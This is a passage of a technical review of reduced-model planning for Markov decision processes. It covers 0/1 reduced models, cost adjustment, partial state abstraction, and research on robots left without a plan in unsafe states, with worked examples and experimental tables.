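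Here $T_{\Phi(s,a)}$ stands for the renormalized probabilities under the selected principle. The result is still a stochastic shortest path problem, so LAO* can run on it without modification.

Conventional reduced models are the special case in which the selector always returns the same principle. The determinizations that Pineda and Zilberstein learned are slightly more flexible, because they can treat driving differently from loading, but they treat every drive alike. A model selector can also distinguish a drive through the corridor from one through the hall.

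The simplest kind of mixed model is the 0/1 reduced model, which keeps either one outcome or all of them for each pair of state and action. The 0 stands for ignoring chance and the 1 for accounting for it fully. The last row of the table above is an example.

A model with an exception bound and $l = 1$ is also a 0/1 reduced model if the counter $j$ is treated as part of the state, because it keeps all outcomes while $j$ is above 0 and one outcome when $j$ is 0. But its level of detail depends on how many exceptions have already occurred, not on where the robot is.

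### A reachable goal is easy to guarantee

Deleting outcomes can make the goal unreachable, as when a model keeps only the failed attempts to board a plane. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that if the full model has a proper policy, at least one 0/1 reduced model avoids this problem. A selector may choose "all outcomes" for every state-action pair, which makes the 0/1 model identical to the full model, where the proper policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

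This guarantee doesn't help find a model that takes little computation to solve, since the model used to prove it takes the most. There is also a determinization that keeps the goal reachable. In each state, at least one outcome of the proper policy's action must reduce the minimum possible number of steps to the goal by one. If the model keeps that outcome in each case, there is a path to the goal from every state.

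A model that keeps the goal reachable can still lead to bad actions, for example if it treats every attempt to board the plane as a success. Requiring the goal to stay reachable rules out some useless models, but both extremes meet that requirement, and it doesn't show where the extra outcomes are worth the planning time.

### The cost of finding a good selector

Even small problems have an enormous number of possible 0/1 models. For an action with three outcomes, a model can keep any one of them or all three, which gives four choices. With ten states and two such actions in each, there are $4^{20}$ models, or about a trillion.

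Saisubramanian and colleagues give worst-case bounds for a less ambitious procedure, which evaluates the available principles for each pair of state and action. Let $\tau_{max}$ be the longest time that one evaluation takes. The time to construct the reduced model is then at most proportional to

$$|A| \cdot 2^{|S|} \cdot \tau_{max} \quad \text{(any portfolio)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad |A| \cdot |S|^2 \cdot \tau_{max} \quad \text{(0/1 models)}.$$

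The size of the portfolio appears in neither bound. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein explain why in a short proof for 0/1 models. Evaluating every principle for every pair would take $|S| \cdot |A| \cdot |Z| \cdot \tau_{max}$, and a portfolio can contain more principles than there are states. But many principles give the same selection. For example, the most likely outcome of an action may also be the one that looks best according to the heuristic. Only the number of different selections matters. A 0/1 model keeps either a single outcome, which could be any of the $|S|$ states, or all outcomes, so there are at most $|S| + 1$ selections per pair. Replacing $|Z|$ with this number gives the second bound.

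Without the 0/1 restriction, a principle could keep any non-empty set of states, and there are $2^{|S|} - 1$ of these. (The same calculation would add a factor of $|S|$ to the first bound, which makes little difference next to the exponential.)

Both bounds assume that an action might lead to any state, which is rarely true. The largest of the three racetracks on which Pineda and Zilberstein compared the best possible models had 24,587 states and nine actions, so the bound for 0/1 models is about 5.4 billion evaluations. But if each action has at most six outcomes, there are only seven selections per state-action pair and about 1.5 million evaluations. Allowing every combination of outcomes would raise this to about 14 million. In practice, the number of outcomes per action therefore matters much more than the formulas imply.

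The time each evaluation takes may be the larger problem. If the planner judges a selection by solving the resulting model and simulating the agent's behavior, a million evaluations would take too long for any problem hard enough to need a reduced model.

The bounds also do not account for how choices interact. The earlier example with actions A and B, where A is better, has nine 0/1 models. The table shows which action the planner would choose in each. The labels give the further costs that the model keeps, with the planner's estimates in brackets.

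| | B keeps 5 (6) | B keeps 95 (96) | B keeps both (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps 10 (11) | B | A | A |
| A keeps 100 (101) | B | B | B |
| A keeps both (20) | B | A | A |

From the top left corner, keeping both outcomes for B corrects the decision, but keeping both for A does not. As in the proof about submodularity, the value of changing one action depends on which outcomes the model keeps for the other. A procedure that evaluates each pair separately can fail to account for this.

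Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude that practical selectors have to be approximate and suggest basing them on heuristics or state features, such as the width of a passage.

### Charging for the outcomes left out

Their second proposal, cost adjustment, leaves the selection of outcomes alone and changes the costs. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, all in the full model. The adjusted cost is this amount minus the expected optimal cost of continuing from the outcomes that the reduced model keeps:

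$$C'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \sum_{s' \in \theta'(s,a)} T'(s' \,|\, s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

The set $\theta'(s,a)$ contains the states that the kept outcomes lead to. Since $Q^*(s,a)$ is the action's own cost plus the average cost of continuing from all its outcomes, the formula amounts to

$$C'(s,a) = C(s,a) + \big(\text{average } V^* \text{ over all outcomes} - \text{average } V^* \text{ over kept outcomes}\big).$$

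The expression in brackets is added to the action's cost to account for the outcomes the model leaves out. It raises the cost if those outcomes are worse than the ones that remain.

In the example of the robot beside the road, suppose the model keeps only the "no slide" outcome. The stretch then ends without further costs, so there is nothing to subtract. The adjusted costs, 6 for going fast and 4 for going slowly, equal the true expected costs. A planner that ignores chance now chooses to go slowly instead of fast.

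The adjustment also works over two stretches. The optimal cost of the second stretch is 4, so the adjusted costs on the first stretch are $10 - 4 = 6$ and $8 - 4 = 4$. The robot goes slowly on both stretches, whether or not it slides. Its expected cost is 8, which is optimal and slightly below the 8.04 for $k = 1$ with ordinary costs.

Saisubramanian and colleagues state the general result: if a cost-adjusted model preserves the agent's ability to reach the goal, it leads to optimal choices in the original problem. The formula itself shows why. Take the Bellman equation of the reduced model and insert the true optimal costs $V^*$. The expression that the planner minimizes becomes

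$$C'(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T'(s' \,|\, s,a)\, V^*(s') = Q^*(s,a),$$

because the two sums cancel. The planner is then comparing the true value of each action, even if it believes that each action has only one outcome.

A plan can be incomplete even when the choices in it are optimal. The robot now takes the consequences of a slide into account when it chooses its speed, but if recovering takes several decisions, the plan still contains no action for the moment after the slide.

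### When adjusted costs turn negative

An adjusted cost is negative whenever $Q^*(s,a)$ is less than the average optimal cost of the kept outcomes. This happens when the kept outcomes are worse than the full set by more than the action's own cost. It never happens in a model that keeps the best outcome of each action, but it often does in one that keeps the worst.

For action A in the example above, $Q^*$ is 20. If the model keeps only the further cost of 100, the adjusted cost is $20 - 100 = -80$. The total is still correct, since $-80 + 100 = 20$, but search algorithms such as A* normally rely on costs that are zero or more. They discard a route once its cost appears higher than another's, even though a later negative cost could have made its total lower.

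Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that the adjustment may create cycles with a negative total cost, which a planner could repeat forever to keep lowering its total. This cannot happen in a determinization with exact values, although individual costs can be negative. Each state in a cycle is the outcome of the step before it, so its $V^*$ is subtracted once. The cycle's total cost is therefore the sum of $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ over its steps, and no term is negative because $V^*(s)$ is the minimum of $Q^*(s,a)$ over the actions available in $s$.

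However, a cycle can have zero cost. In the first river example, wading has an optimal expected cost of 2 and sends the traveler back to the bank half the time. If the model keeps only the "back to the bank" outcome, the adjusted cost of wading is $2 - 2 = 0$. The planner may then choose wading, which never leaves the bank in this model, over the bridge at a cost of 3. The result about optimal choices therefore requires that the agent can still reach the goal. When the costs are estimates, the terms no longer cancel exactly, so cycles with negative cost are also possible.

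### Learning the adjusted costs from sample problems

Cost adjustment is circular because the formula requires the optimal costs of the full model, and a planner that already had them wouldn't need a reduced model.

Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore estimate the adjusted costs from features of the state. They generate sample problems, solve them exactly, and calculate the adjusted cost of each action in them. They then fit a function $g$ that predicts this cost from the state's features $\vec{f}(s)$ and the action, so that $C'(s,a) = g(\vec{f}(s), a)$, and use it in the target problem. In the building, one feature that distinguishes the hall from the corridor would be enough. The fitted function would assign going fast a cost of 1.1 in the hall and 6 in the corridor, and a classical planner could use these costs for a building of any size.

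The method depends on being supplied with the right features. Suppose a robot misses a turn with probability 0.1. A miss has a cost of 5 if another turn is nearby and 95 if not, so the surcharge should be 0.5 near another turn and 9.5 elsewhere. If no feature records the distance to the next turn and both cases are equally common in the samples, the learned surcharge will be 5 for both. The robot will then be too cautious when another turn is nearby and too bold when there isn't one, which is the fault that state-by-state selection was supposed to remove.

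### Results from the sailing domain

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these ideas on a standard problem in which a boat crosses a grid while the wind changes direction at random. They applied learned costs to two models, the most-likely-outcome determinization and a 0/1 reduced model, using A* for problems without chance and LAO* for the others. They averaged the results over 100 trials and included replanning time. On most problems, the 0/1 model with learned costs was almost optimal and kept the speed advantage of a reduced model. They report similar results in several other domains.

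Because that model combined two changes, its success doesn't show how much each one contributed. A later experiment by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein helps to separate them. They ran a 0/1 model with ordinary costs on six sailing problems, with three grid sizes and the goal either in the opposite corner or in the middle. They used a different selector, which uses the full model where the agent is likely to reach a state that a person has marked as unsafe. The table gives the lowest and highest figures over the six problems, with time savings relative to solving the full model.

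| Model | Cost above the optimum | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome everywhere | 39% to 88% | 76% to 99.8% |
| Two outcomes everywhere | 13% to 80% | 40% to 90% |
| 0/1 model | 1.6% to 7.1% | 72% to 97% |

The 0/1 model had by far the lowest cost on every problem. So, at least in this domain, choosing the level of detail for each state can give near-optimal results even without adjusting costs.

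The comparison with the two-outcome model is more interesting because that model also includes more detail than a determinization but spreads it evenly. It performed worse than the 0/1 model on all six problems and saved less time on five of them. Adding a second outcome everywhere made the planner consider more possibilities where they hardly mattered, while the model still left out some important ones.

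### Measuring the effect of what is left out

The effect of ignoring outcomes can also guide the choice of simplification. In *Adaptive Outcome Selection for Planning with Reduced Models* (2019), Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein measure a model's "reduction impact" based on the values of the outcomes it ignores. They use this measure as a heuristic for switching between a deterministic model and the full one.

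A simple way to apply the idea to the building would be to calculate how much the missing swerves add to each action's expected cost. In the corridor, they add $0.1 \cdot 50 = 5$ for going fast and $0.02 \cdot 50 = 1$ for going slowly. In the hall, they add 0.1 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, the planner would use the full model in the corridor and a deterministic one in the hall, which is the best combination in the first table. In a large problem, the values would have to be estimated, since calculating them exactly again requires solving the full model.

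Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested their method in three domains, including one about when to charge an electric car, for which they used real data from a university campus. They found that it improved the model in selected states without giving up much of the time saved. Saisubramanian's thesis summary, *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making* (2019), places this kind of selection in a broader framework that balances a model's simplicity against awareness of known risks.

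### Varying the detail of states instead of outcomes

A planner can also save time by merging similar states. *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Partial State Abstractions* (Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model that merges states in some parts of a problem but not in others. Its example is a satellite that photographs five places on Earth. The satellite's position and its camera's direction have 189 combinations, and each place has one of three weather levels, so there are $189 \cdot 3^5 = 45{,}927$ states. Grouping the positions into three-by-three blocks and reducing the weather to two levels leaves $21 \cdot 2^5 = 672$ abstract states.

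The transition probabilities between abstract states are averages. If $\psi(s)$ is the weight of an original state $s$ within its abstract state $\bar{s}$, then

$$\bar{T}(\bar{s}' \,|\, \bar{s}, a) = \sum_{s \in \bar{s}} \psi(s) \sum_{s' \in \bar{s}'} T(s' \,|\, s, a).$$

A partially abstract model expands some abstract states back into the original states they contain. If it expands all of them, it is the full model again, and if it expands none, it is the fully abstract one. The agent uses it as follows:

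1. Before starting, it solves the fully abstract model, which provides a rough plan for every original state.
2. When it enters an abstract state for the first time, it expands that state and any others that seem important, such as those near a place to photograph.
3. It solves this partially abstract model and replaces the rough plan for the original states inside its current abstract state.
4. If the planner runs out of time, the agent falls back on the rough plan.

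The biggest test problem has 110,592 states, grouped into 768 abstract states of 144 each. Expanding only the current abstract state reduces the model to $767 + 144 = 911$ states.

Nashed and colleagues compared three ways of choosing what to expand. The two that also expanded abstract states near the places of interest performed nearly as well as solving the full model, in a small fraction of the time. On large problems, the method was faster by several orders of magnitude, although some of the full-model times are projections because the full model was too large to solve. On small problems, the overhead of building several models outweighed the benefit.

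They also prove a lower limit on the quality of the resulting behavior. It applies if states in the same group have rewards, and chances of moving to any other group, that differ by at most a fixed amount. The agent then does at least as well as a pessimistic calculation on the abstract model predicts. The 0/1 reduced model has no comparable result. But the limit depends only on the abstract model, so it doesn't rise as the agent expands more states, and it may be low if states in the same group differ a lot.

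A reduced model deletes outcomes, so the agent can end up in a state for which it has no plan. Merging states always leaves the agent with at least a rough plan, but the averaging can hide where a danger lies. Suppose one of nine cells in a block contains a hole with a penalty of 90. If the cells have equal weight, entering any of them appears to carry a penalty of 10. A robot that plans from a distance may avoid the whole block even though there is a safe path through it, and it will not find that path unless the planner expands the block.

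The methods can be combined. Nashed and colleagues note that their algorithm works with any planner for Markov decision processes, including one based on determinization, and cite *Adaptive Outcome Selection* as an example. An agent could therefore merge states in distant regions and limit the number of outcomes in nearby ones.

A follow-up paper, *Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs* (Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), replaced the fixed rules for expansion with deep reinforcement learning. The program learns which abstraction to use while the agent is operating, from easily computed features that summarize how rewards and transitions are distributed. On a standard test domain, it did better than several simpler methods, including a strong hand-written rule.

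### Deciding where to trust a model and where to think

A similar choice arises for robots that handle ropes or cloth. Their planners often use a simplified model of the object, whose predictions are sometimes wrong. *Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model* (McConachie, Power and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that learns where the simplified model is reliable. The result is in effect a selector that the planner uses to avoid the regions where the model is wrong, whereas a 0/1 model would add detail in those regions.

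More recent work varies the planning effort. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, treat the decision to plan as an action. At each step, a supervising program either chooses settings for the planner and runs it for a fixed period, or has the agent take the best action found so far. Planning carries a penalty that depends on the state, and the world may change while the planner runs, as when a current carries an underwater robot.

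Reinforcement learning trains the supervising program on many related problems, so the program needs little computation while the agent acts. It can also postpone planning until more information is available. For example, a robot that can't open doors does better if it checks whether a door is open before planning routes on the other side. In tests on two families of problems, Budd and colleagues found that their method outperformed existing methods, both those that plan only at the start and those that plan along the way.

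Their method doesn't choose which outcomes to keep, although the settings it controls could in principle include the exception bound or the choice of reduced model. It relates to reduced models most closely through the question of where an agent should stop to plan. In their main example, a robot crosses a radioactive area and absorbs radiation while it thinks, so it does best to pause in the safer parts and plan far enough ahead to cross the dangerous ones without stopping.

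## Being caught without a plan in an unsafe state

A robot that slides off a sidewalk may land in front of a car. If its plan has no action for that situation, it has to compute a new plan while standing in the road. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein pointed out in 2019 that existing reduced-model methods assumed an agent could stop and replan in any state. They proposed using the full model wherever a surprise is likely to leave the agent in a state where stopping to plan is unsafe.

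### Replanning as a side effect

An agent with a complete plan for the full model never has to replan, so the need to replan comes from simplifying the model. Replanning usually takes only some time, but it can be dangerous on a road, or in the middle of an intersection where a self-driving car has just missed its turn.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call replanning in unsafe states a negative side effect, a term Amodei and colleagues used in 2016 for the unwanted effects of an agent whose objective covers only part of its environment. The agent can fully observe unsafe replanning, which is avoidable because the planner could have kept the omitted outcome in its model. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also class it as irreversible, presumably because the agent cannot undo the time it spent in danger.

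Planning with the full model would prevent the problem but lose the time that the reduced model saves. A determinization that keeps the slide would also give the robot a plan for the road, but finding the right determinization for a whole problem is hard. Penalizing the agent for replanning in unsafe states would not change a plan made with a model without slides, because a planner can take the penalty into account only if its model includes the outcome that leads to it. The penalty could still help to compare whole reduced models, but Saisubramanian and Zilberstein consider an exhaustive search through them too computationally demanding.

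### The states a model leaves uncovered

They define the negative side effects of a reduced model $M'$ as a set of states:

$$NSE(M') = \{\, s' \;|\; T(s'|s,a) > 0 \,\wedge\, D(s') = \text{true} \,\wedge\, s' \notin \theta'(s,a) \,\}$$

A state $s'$ belongs to the set if some action $a$ in some state $s$ meets all three conditions:

- $T(s'|s,a) > 0$: in the full model, the action can lead to $s'$.
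- $D(s') = \text{true}$: a person has judged it risky for the agent to stop and plan in $s'$. This makes $s'$ an unsafe replanning state.
- $s' \notin \theta'(s,a)$: the reduced model has deleted this outcome of the action.

The road meets all three conditions if the robot's model ignores slides. A lawn beside the sidewalk would fail the second condition, because the robot can safely stop there and plan. The set is empty for the full model, because no outcome meets the third condition.

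The set depends on the model, not on any particular plan, so it can include states that the agent never reaches without a plan. The robot may never take the action that could make it slide, or its plan may already cover the road because its route crosses there. The definition also ignores probability, so the road is in the set whether the robot slides once in a million trips or every other trip. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore counted events instead of states in their experiments, recording how often the agent reached an unsafe replanning state without an action to execute. Each such event is called an unsafe replan below.

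### Adding detail before the danger

To plan for an unsafe state, the robot needs a model that includes the outcomes leading to it. A more detailed model of the unsafe state itself isn't enough. Suppose the robot's model keeps only the "no slide" outcome on the sidewalk but describes the road in full. LAO* follows only the outcomes in the model, so it never reaches the road and computes no action for it. If the model also includes the slide, the road becomes reachable and a complete plan must contain an action for it.

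Modeling an unsafe state in detail helps when that state can lead to another unsafe state. For example, a robot trying to get back to the sidewalk may slip into the next lane, and if its plan ignores this possibility, it will again be caught without one.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's selector applies this idea in a 0/1 reduced model. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies features that identify unsafe replanning states, such as being on a road.
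2. The program takes random walks of limited length through the target problem and turns the parts they visit into small sample problems. Small instances from the same domain can serve instead.
3. It solves the samples with LAO* and computes how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe replanning state.
4. It uses the full model in every state where this probability is at least 0.25 for one or more unsafe states, and the most likely outcome everywhere else.

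The estimates in the experiments came from thirty samples. Such estimates approach the true probabilities as the number of samples and the length of the walks increase. Lowering the threshold applies the full model to more states, including those where a dangerous outcome is rare, but makes planning slower.

This threshold concerns only unsafe states, whereas RFF's covers any departure from the plan. The selector also finishes its estimates before planning begins, while RFF checks its threshold as it builds the plan.

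The paper doesn't specify how the agent behaves in the samples the program uses to compute these probabilities, which could matter a great deal. Suppose that going fast causes a slide with probability 0.4, going slowly never does, and slides are bad enough that the optimal plan is to go slowly. If the program assumes optimal behavior, the chance of reaching the road is 0, so the selector keeps only the most likely outcome, "no slide". Going fast then looks safe, so the robot goes fast and slides on 40 percent of its trips. If the program instead considers all available actions, it finds the 0.4 probability and uses the full model.

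The method also depends on the person's list of features, because a danger missing from the list won't prompt the selector to add detail nearby. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein planned to reduce this dependence by learning the features from samples or human demonstrations.

### Three test domains

The first test domain is an electric car parked at work. The car can charge, sell electricity back to the grid or do nothing, and its owner may return earlier than expected. The aim is to trade electricity profitably and still have enough charge when the owner leaves. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein chose 25 representative cases from four months of charging records at an American university and changed the parking times to allow stays of up to eight hours. They tested each case with four reward functions.

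The other two domains were the racetrack and the sailing problem. The racetrack was harder than usual because it had a 0.2 chance that a change of speed would be off by one unit, in addition to the usual 0.1 chance of slipping.

The features that marked a state as unsafe differed by domain:

- **Electric car:** the time left before departure, whether it was a peak hour, and whether the battery held enough charge to sell.
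- **Racetrack:** whether the next state was a wall, a pothole or the goal, and whether the car was moving away from the goal.
- **Sailing:** the angle between the boat's intended direction and the wind, and whether the boat was moving away from the goal.

Several of these features relate more to wasted effort than to danger. A boat heading away from its goal is losing time, but its crew can probably stop and think.

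The table shows the average number of unsafe replans over 100 trials for the selector's 0/1 model, a model that keeps the most likely outcome everywhere, and one that greedily selects two outcomes everywhere. In the sailing problem names, the number is the grid size, and the letter shows whether the goal is in the opposite corner (C) or in the middle (M).

| Problem | 0/1 model | Most likely outcome | Two outcomes |
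|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car, rewards 1 | 0 | 12.91 | 7.16 |
| Electric car, rewards 2 | 0 | 11.88 | 6.60 |
| Electric car, rewards 3 | 0 | 19.42 | 8.24 |
| Electric car, rewards 4 | 0 | 19.90 | 12.09 |
| Racetrack, Square-3 | 0.20 | 20.80 | 0 |
| Racetrack, Square-4 | 7.20 | 21.90 | 10.73 |
| Racetrack, Square-5 | 9.03 | 21.20 | 16.30 |
| Racetrack, Ring-3 | 0 | 23.40 | 0 |
| Racetrack, Ring-5 | 17.00 | 26.20 | 11.58 |
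| Racetrack, Ring-6 | 3.28 | 28.00 | 3.33 |
| Sailing, 20 (C) | 0 | 51.4 | 30.26 |
| Sailing, 40 (C) | 9.88 | 13.51 | 15.98 |
| Sailing, 80 (C) | 13.25 | 50.3 | 16.7 |
| Sailing, 20 (M) | 0.12 | 50.09 | 14.82 |
| Sailing, 40 (M) | 1.11 | 9.59 | 33.15 |
| Sailing, 80 (M) | 0 | 52.9 | 11.61 |

The 0/1 model had the fewest unsafe replans, or tied for the fewest, on 14 of the 16 problems, and had none on seven. The paper gives no margins of error, so very small differences, such as the one on Ring-6, may be due to chance.

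The electric car figures are probably totals over the 25 cases. An eight-hour stay has only 16 half-hour steps, with at most one surprise per step, so 19.90 cannot be the average per stay. If it is a total, the average is about 0.8 per stay.

The clearest exception is Ring-5, where the two-outcome model had 11.58 unsafe replans and the 0/1 model had 17.00. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein don't explain this result. Perhaps many states on this track fell just below the threshold. The 0/1 model keeps only one outcome in such states, while the two-outcome model keeps two in every state.

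Keeping more outcomes did not always reduce unsafe replans. On both sailing problems with a grid size of 40, the two-outcome model had more unsafe replans than the determinization, and on one more than three times as many. A more detailed model can send the boat along a different route, where it may meet more of the unsafe states the model still leaves out. The greedy choice may also omit the most likely outcome if it favors outcomes that look good.

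### Cost and planning time

The 0/1 model also had the lowest cost on 15 of the 16 problems, including all six sailing problems. The next table gives the lowest and highest figures for the other two domains. Costs are relative to the optimum, and time savings are relative to solving the full model.

| Domain and model | Cost above the optimum | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Electric car, most likely outcome | 28% to 39% | 31% to 56% |
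| Electric car, two outcomes | 27% to 48% | 16% to 29% |
| Electric car, 0/1 model | 5% to 11% | 21% to 46% |
| Racetrack, most likely outcome | 9% to 58% | 94% to 99.9% |
| Racetrack, two outcomes | 6% to 30% | 34% to 99% |
| Racetrack, 0/1 model | 0.3% to 17% | 92% to 99.7% |

The paper's table of unsafe replans lists a track called Ring-3, where its table of costs and times lists Ring-4. This is probably a labeling error, but the two results may come from different tracks.

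Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that their approach reduces unsafe replanning without significantly affecting the time saved. This is fair for the racetrack results, but less so for the electric car. With the second reward function, for example, the determinization saved 36 percent of the time and the 0/1 model saved 22 percent. On Square-5 and the sailing problem 80 (M), the 0/1 model saved slightly more time than the determinization. The times include replanning, so a model that is slower to solve can still save time overall if it leads to less replanning.

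A model can do well on cost and badly on unsafe replans, or the reverse. On Ring-5, the 0/1 model had more unsafe replans than the two-outcome model but a lower cost (17 percent above the optimum, compared with 30 percent). On the sailing problem 40 (M), the two-outcome model had many more unsafe replans than the determinization but a much lower cost (38 percent above the optimum, compared with 66 percent).

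The comparison did not include Pineda and Zilberstein's continual planning, in which the agent prepares its next plan during the current action. A robot using it could start planning for a slide while still on the sidewalk, and would be caught without a plan only if planning took longer than the action. Continual planning might therefore prevent some unsafe replans without changing the model.

### Danger, missing plans and harm

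A count of unsafe replans measures how often the agent entered a risky state and had no plan there. It leaves out the times the agent entered such a state with a plan, and it doesn't measure how much harm followed in either case.

A made-up example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a slide has a cost of 10, which covers the robot's lost time but not the danger to traffic. With the slide probabilities used earlier, the expected cost is $1 + 0.1 \cdot 10 = 2$ for going fast and $3 + 0.02 \cdot 10 = 3.2$ for going slowly. A robot that plans with the full model therefore goes fast and has an action ready in case it slides. A second robot has no plan for slides, but a fixed speed limit makes it go slowly. Suppose also that a slide leads to a collision 1 percent of the time if the robot moves away at once, and 3 percent of the time if it has to plan first.

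| Robot | Slides per 1,000 trips | Unsafe replans | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a plan for slides | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Slow, without a plan for slides | 20 | 20 | 0.6 |

The first robot has no unsafe replans, which means only that it always has an action ready. It enters the road five times as often as the second and causes more collisions.

The electric car results are open to the same doubt. If the car can no longer reach the required charge in the time left, no plan can prevent the owner from leaving with too little. The 0/1 model's score of zero therefore doesn't mean that every owner left with enough charge. The model's low costs are better evidence that owners did, because the problem includes a large penalty for such failures.

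*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which is about learned models of an environment, separates two errors. A hazard may be missing from the costs, or the costs may include it while an inaccurate prediction makes it look smaller than it is. Deleting slides from a model causes the second kind of error, and restoring them corrects it. The fast robot in the example has the first kind, which more detail about outcomes can't fix. The label $D$ doesn't fix it either, because the selector uses the label only to decide where to add detail. The planner still minimizes the original costs, so it doesn't avoid a state just because a person has marked it as unsafe.

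A planner can instead rule out dangerous actions directly. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) describes one that accepts an action only if every possible outcome is safe. In its example, a robot on a grid may move right from its starting cell, but not from certain cells near the edge, where an unintended outcome could take it into an unsafe cell. Unlike a count of unsafe replans, this rule addresses entry into harmful states. But it ignores probability, so it would forbid the robot beside the road from moving at either speed, because both can cause a slide. If a robot is already in an unsafe state, the planner finds a solution only if a single step can restore safety.

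### From deleted outcomes to unknown effects

Replanning in unsafe states seems to have received little direct attention since 2019, when the paper appeared at a workshop on AI safety. Shlomo Zilberstein's dblp page lists no later title on the subject up to 2025. The abstract of *Adaptive Outcome Selection*, published later in 2019, doesn't mention unsafe states.

Zilberstein's group continued to study negative side effects but changed what the term covered. In her 2019 thesis summary, Saisubramanian defined a risk-aware model as one that fully accounts for a known set of risks. A year later, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, addressed effects that are hard to identify in advance and that the agent has to learn about from feedback.

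*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that its model leaves out. Its main example is a robot that has to push a box across a room quickly. The robot's model includes everything the task requires but omits a rug on the way, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it.

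In the 2019 problem, the planner could recover the missing outcome by returning to the full model, but the box-pushing robot has no better model to use. The later definition also covers only effects on the environment, and computing a plan is not such an effect. If a robot stopped in the road to plan, the danger to traffic would count as a side effect, but its lack of a plan would not. The same is true under the broader definition in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, which includes any real-world change that a plan causes and that is not explicitly part of its goal.

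The 2022 article proposes two remedies. In the first, the agent learns a penalty for side effects from human feedback or its own exploration, then reduces the side effects as far as it can within a set limit on how much worse it may perform its main task. In the second, a person changes the environment, for example by putting a protective sheet over the rug. In the box-pushing tests, at most five sample runs were enough to choose a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's plan.

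Neither remedy can be applied to unsafe replanning as it stands. The article covers only side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and its learning method puts the main task ahead of avoiding them. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that these priorities may have to change when safety is at stake. The second remedy might be easier to adapt, since a railing would keep the robot off the road whatever its plan.

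The group's survey of the field, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar), reflects the same change of subject. It compares ten approaches and lists eight as dealing with deterministic side effects, which always occur under the right conditions. Unsafe replanning, by contrast, occurs only when chance produces an outcome that the planner has ignored. Neither the survey nor the 2022 article cites the 2019 paper.

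Two other projects from the group come closer to addressing an agent in trouble without a plan. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (2019), by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, gives a self-driving car a set of exception handlers that can take over from its main decision process when something unexpected happens. They tested the system in simulation and on a working prototype. In *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Svegliato, Basich and colleagues run several safety processes alongside the main task, each responsible for one specified concern, and another program resolves conflicts between their recommendations. They demonstrated this on a simulated planetary rover. A robot with a handler for slides could leave the road at once and compute its next full plan on the sidewalk.

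## Whether learned selection keeps rare harmful outcomes

A handler for slides helps only if a person has thought of slides, and a selector that adds detail beside the road depends on a person's list of dangers. The methods that learn primary outcomes need no such list. They try out reduced models on a small problem and keep the outcomes that lead to good behavior, so there is some reason to hope that they would also keep a rare outcome that does great harm. That hope depends on five premises:

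1. The cost function gives the harm its full weight.
2. The training problem contains the harm.
3. The method's samples reveal it.
4. The score that the method uses to compare models rewards keeping it.
5. What the method learns on the training problem also holds for later ones.

If any of these premises fails, the method may drop the outcome. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether learned selection keeps rare harmful outcomes, and the existing experiments involve fairly common events. In Pineda and Zilberstein's competition domains, every unfavorable outcome that LEARNING-DET kept had a true probability of at least 0.25. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's electric car tests, the owner announced a departure with probability 0.2 at some times and 0.05 at others. The robot calculations below therefore use invented figures, which show how each premise could fail but not how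 often it does.

### The cost assigned to harm

Suppose the robot beside the road slides into it with probability 0.001 if it goes fast and 0.0002 if it goes slowly. As before, going fast costs 1 and going slowly costs 3. The best choice depends on the cost of a slide:

| Cost of a slide | Fast | Slow | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 | 3.1 | fast |
| 2,500 | 3.5 | 3.5 | either |
| 10,000 | 11 | 5 | slow |

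Pineda and Zilberstein capped the cost of any state at 500 in their competition experiments. If the true cost of a slide is 10,000, a planner with that cap goes fast even when it uses the full model. Keeping the slide in the reduced model therefore doesn't lower the capped cost, and a learning method that minimizes that cost can drop it. Pineda and Zilberstein acknowledge that the cap influences the planner's decisions and hides the true impact of dead ends.

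A cap also removes differences in severity among outcomes whose costs exceed it. Suppose one route carries a 0.01 chance of a scrape with a cost of 600, and another carries a 0.009 chance of a collision with a cost of 10,000. The true expected costs are 6 and 90. With a cap of 500 they become 5 and 4.5, so the planner chooses the route with the collision risk.

Raising the cap helps if someone knows roughly how bad the harm can be. But a very high cap makes the planner sensitive to tiny errors in the probabilities. With a cap of 10 million, a probability error of one in a million changes an expected cost by 10, five times the difference in cost between the robot's two speeds.

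LEARNING-DET avoids part of this problem because it ranks success rate before cost. If a slide counts as a failure and the success rates are exact, it ranks going slowly (0.9998) above going fast (0.999), whatever the cap. This repairs the cost premise only for harm that keeps the agent from its goal. If a robot slides into the road, injures a cyclist and then continues to its destination, the run still counts as a success. The designer therefore has to know beforehand which events should count as failures.

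### A training problem without the danger

Learning from a small problem saves time, but a small sidewalk may not border a road at all.

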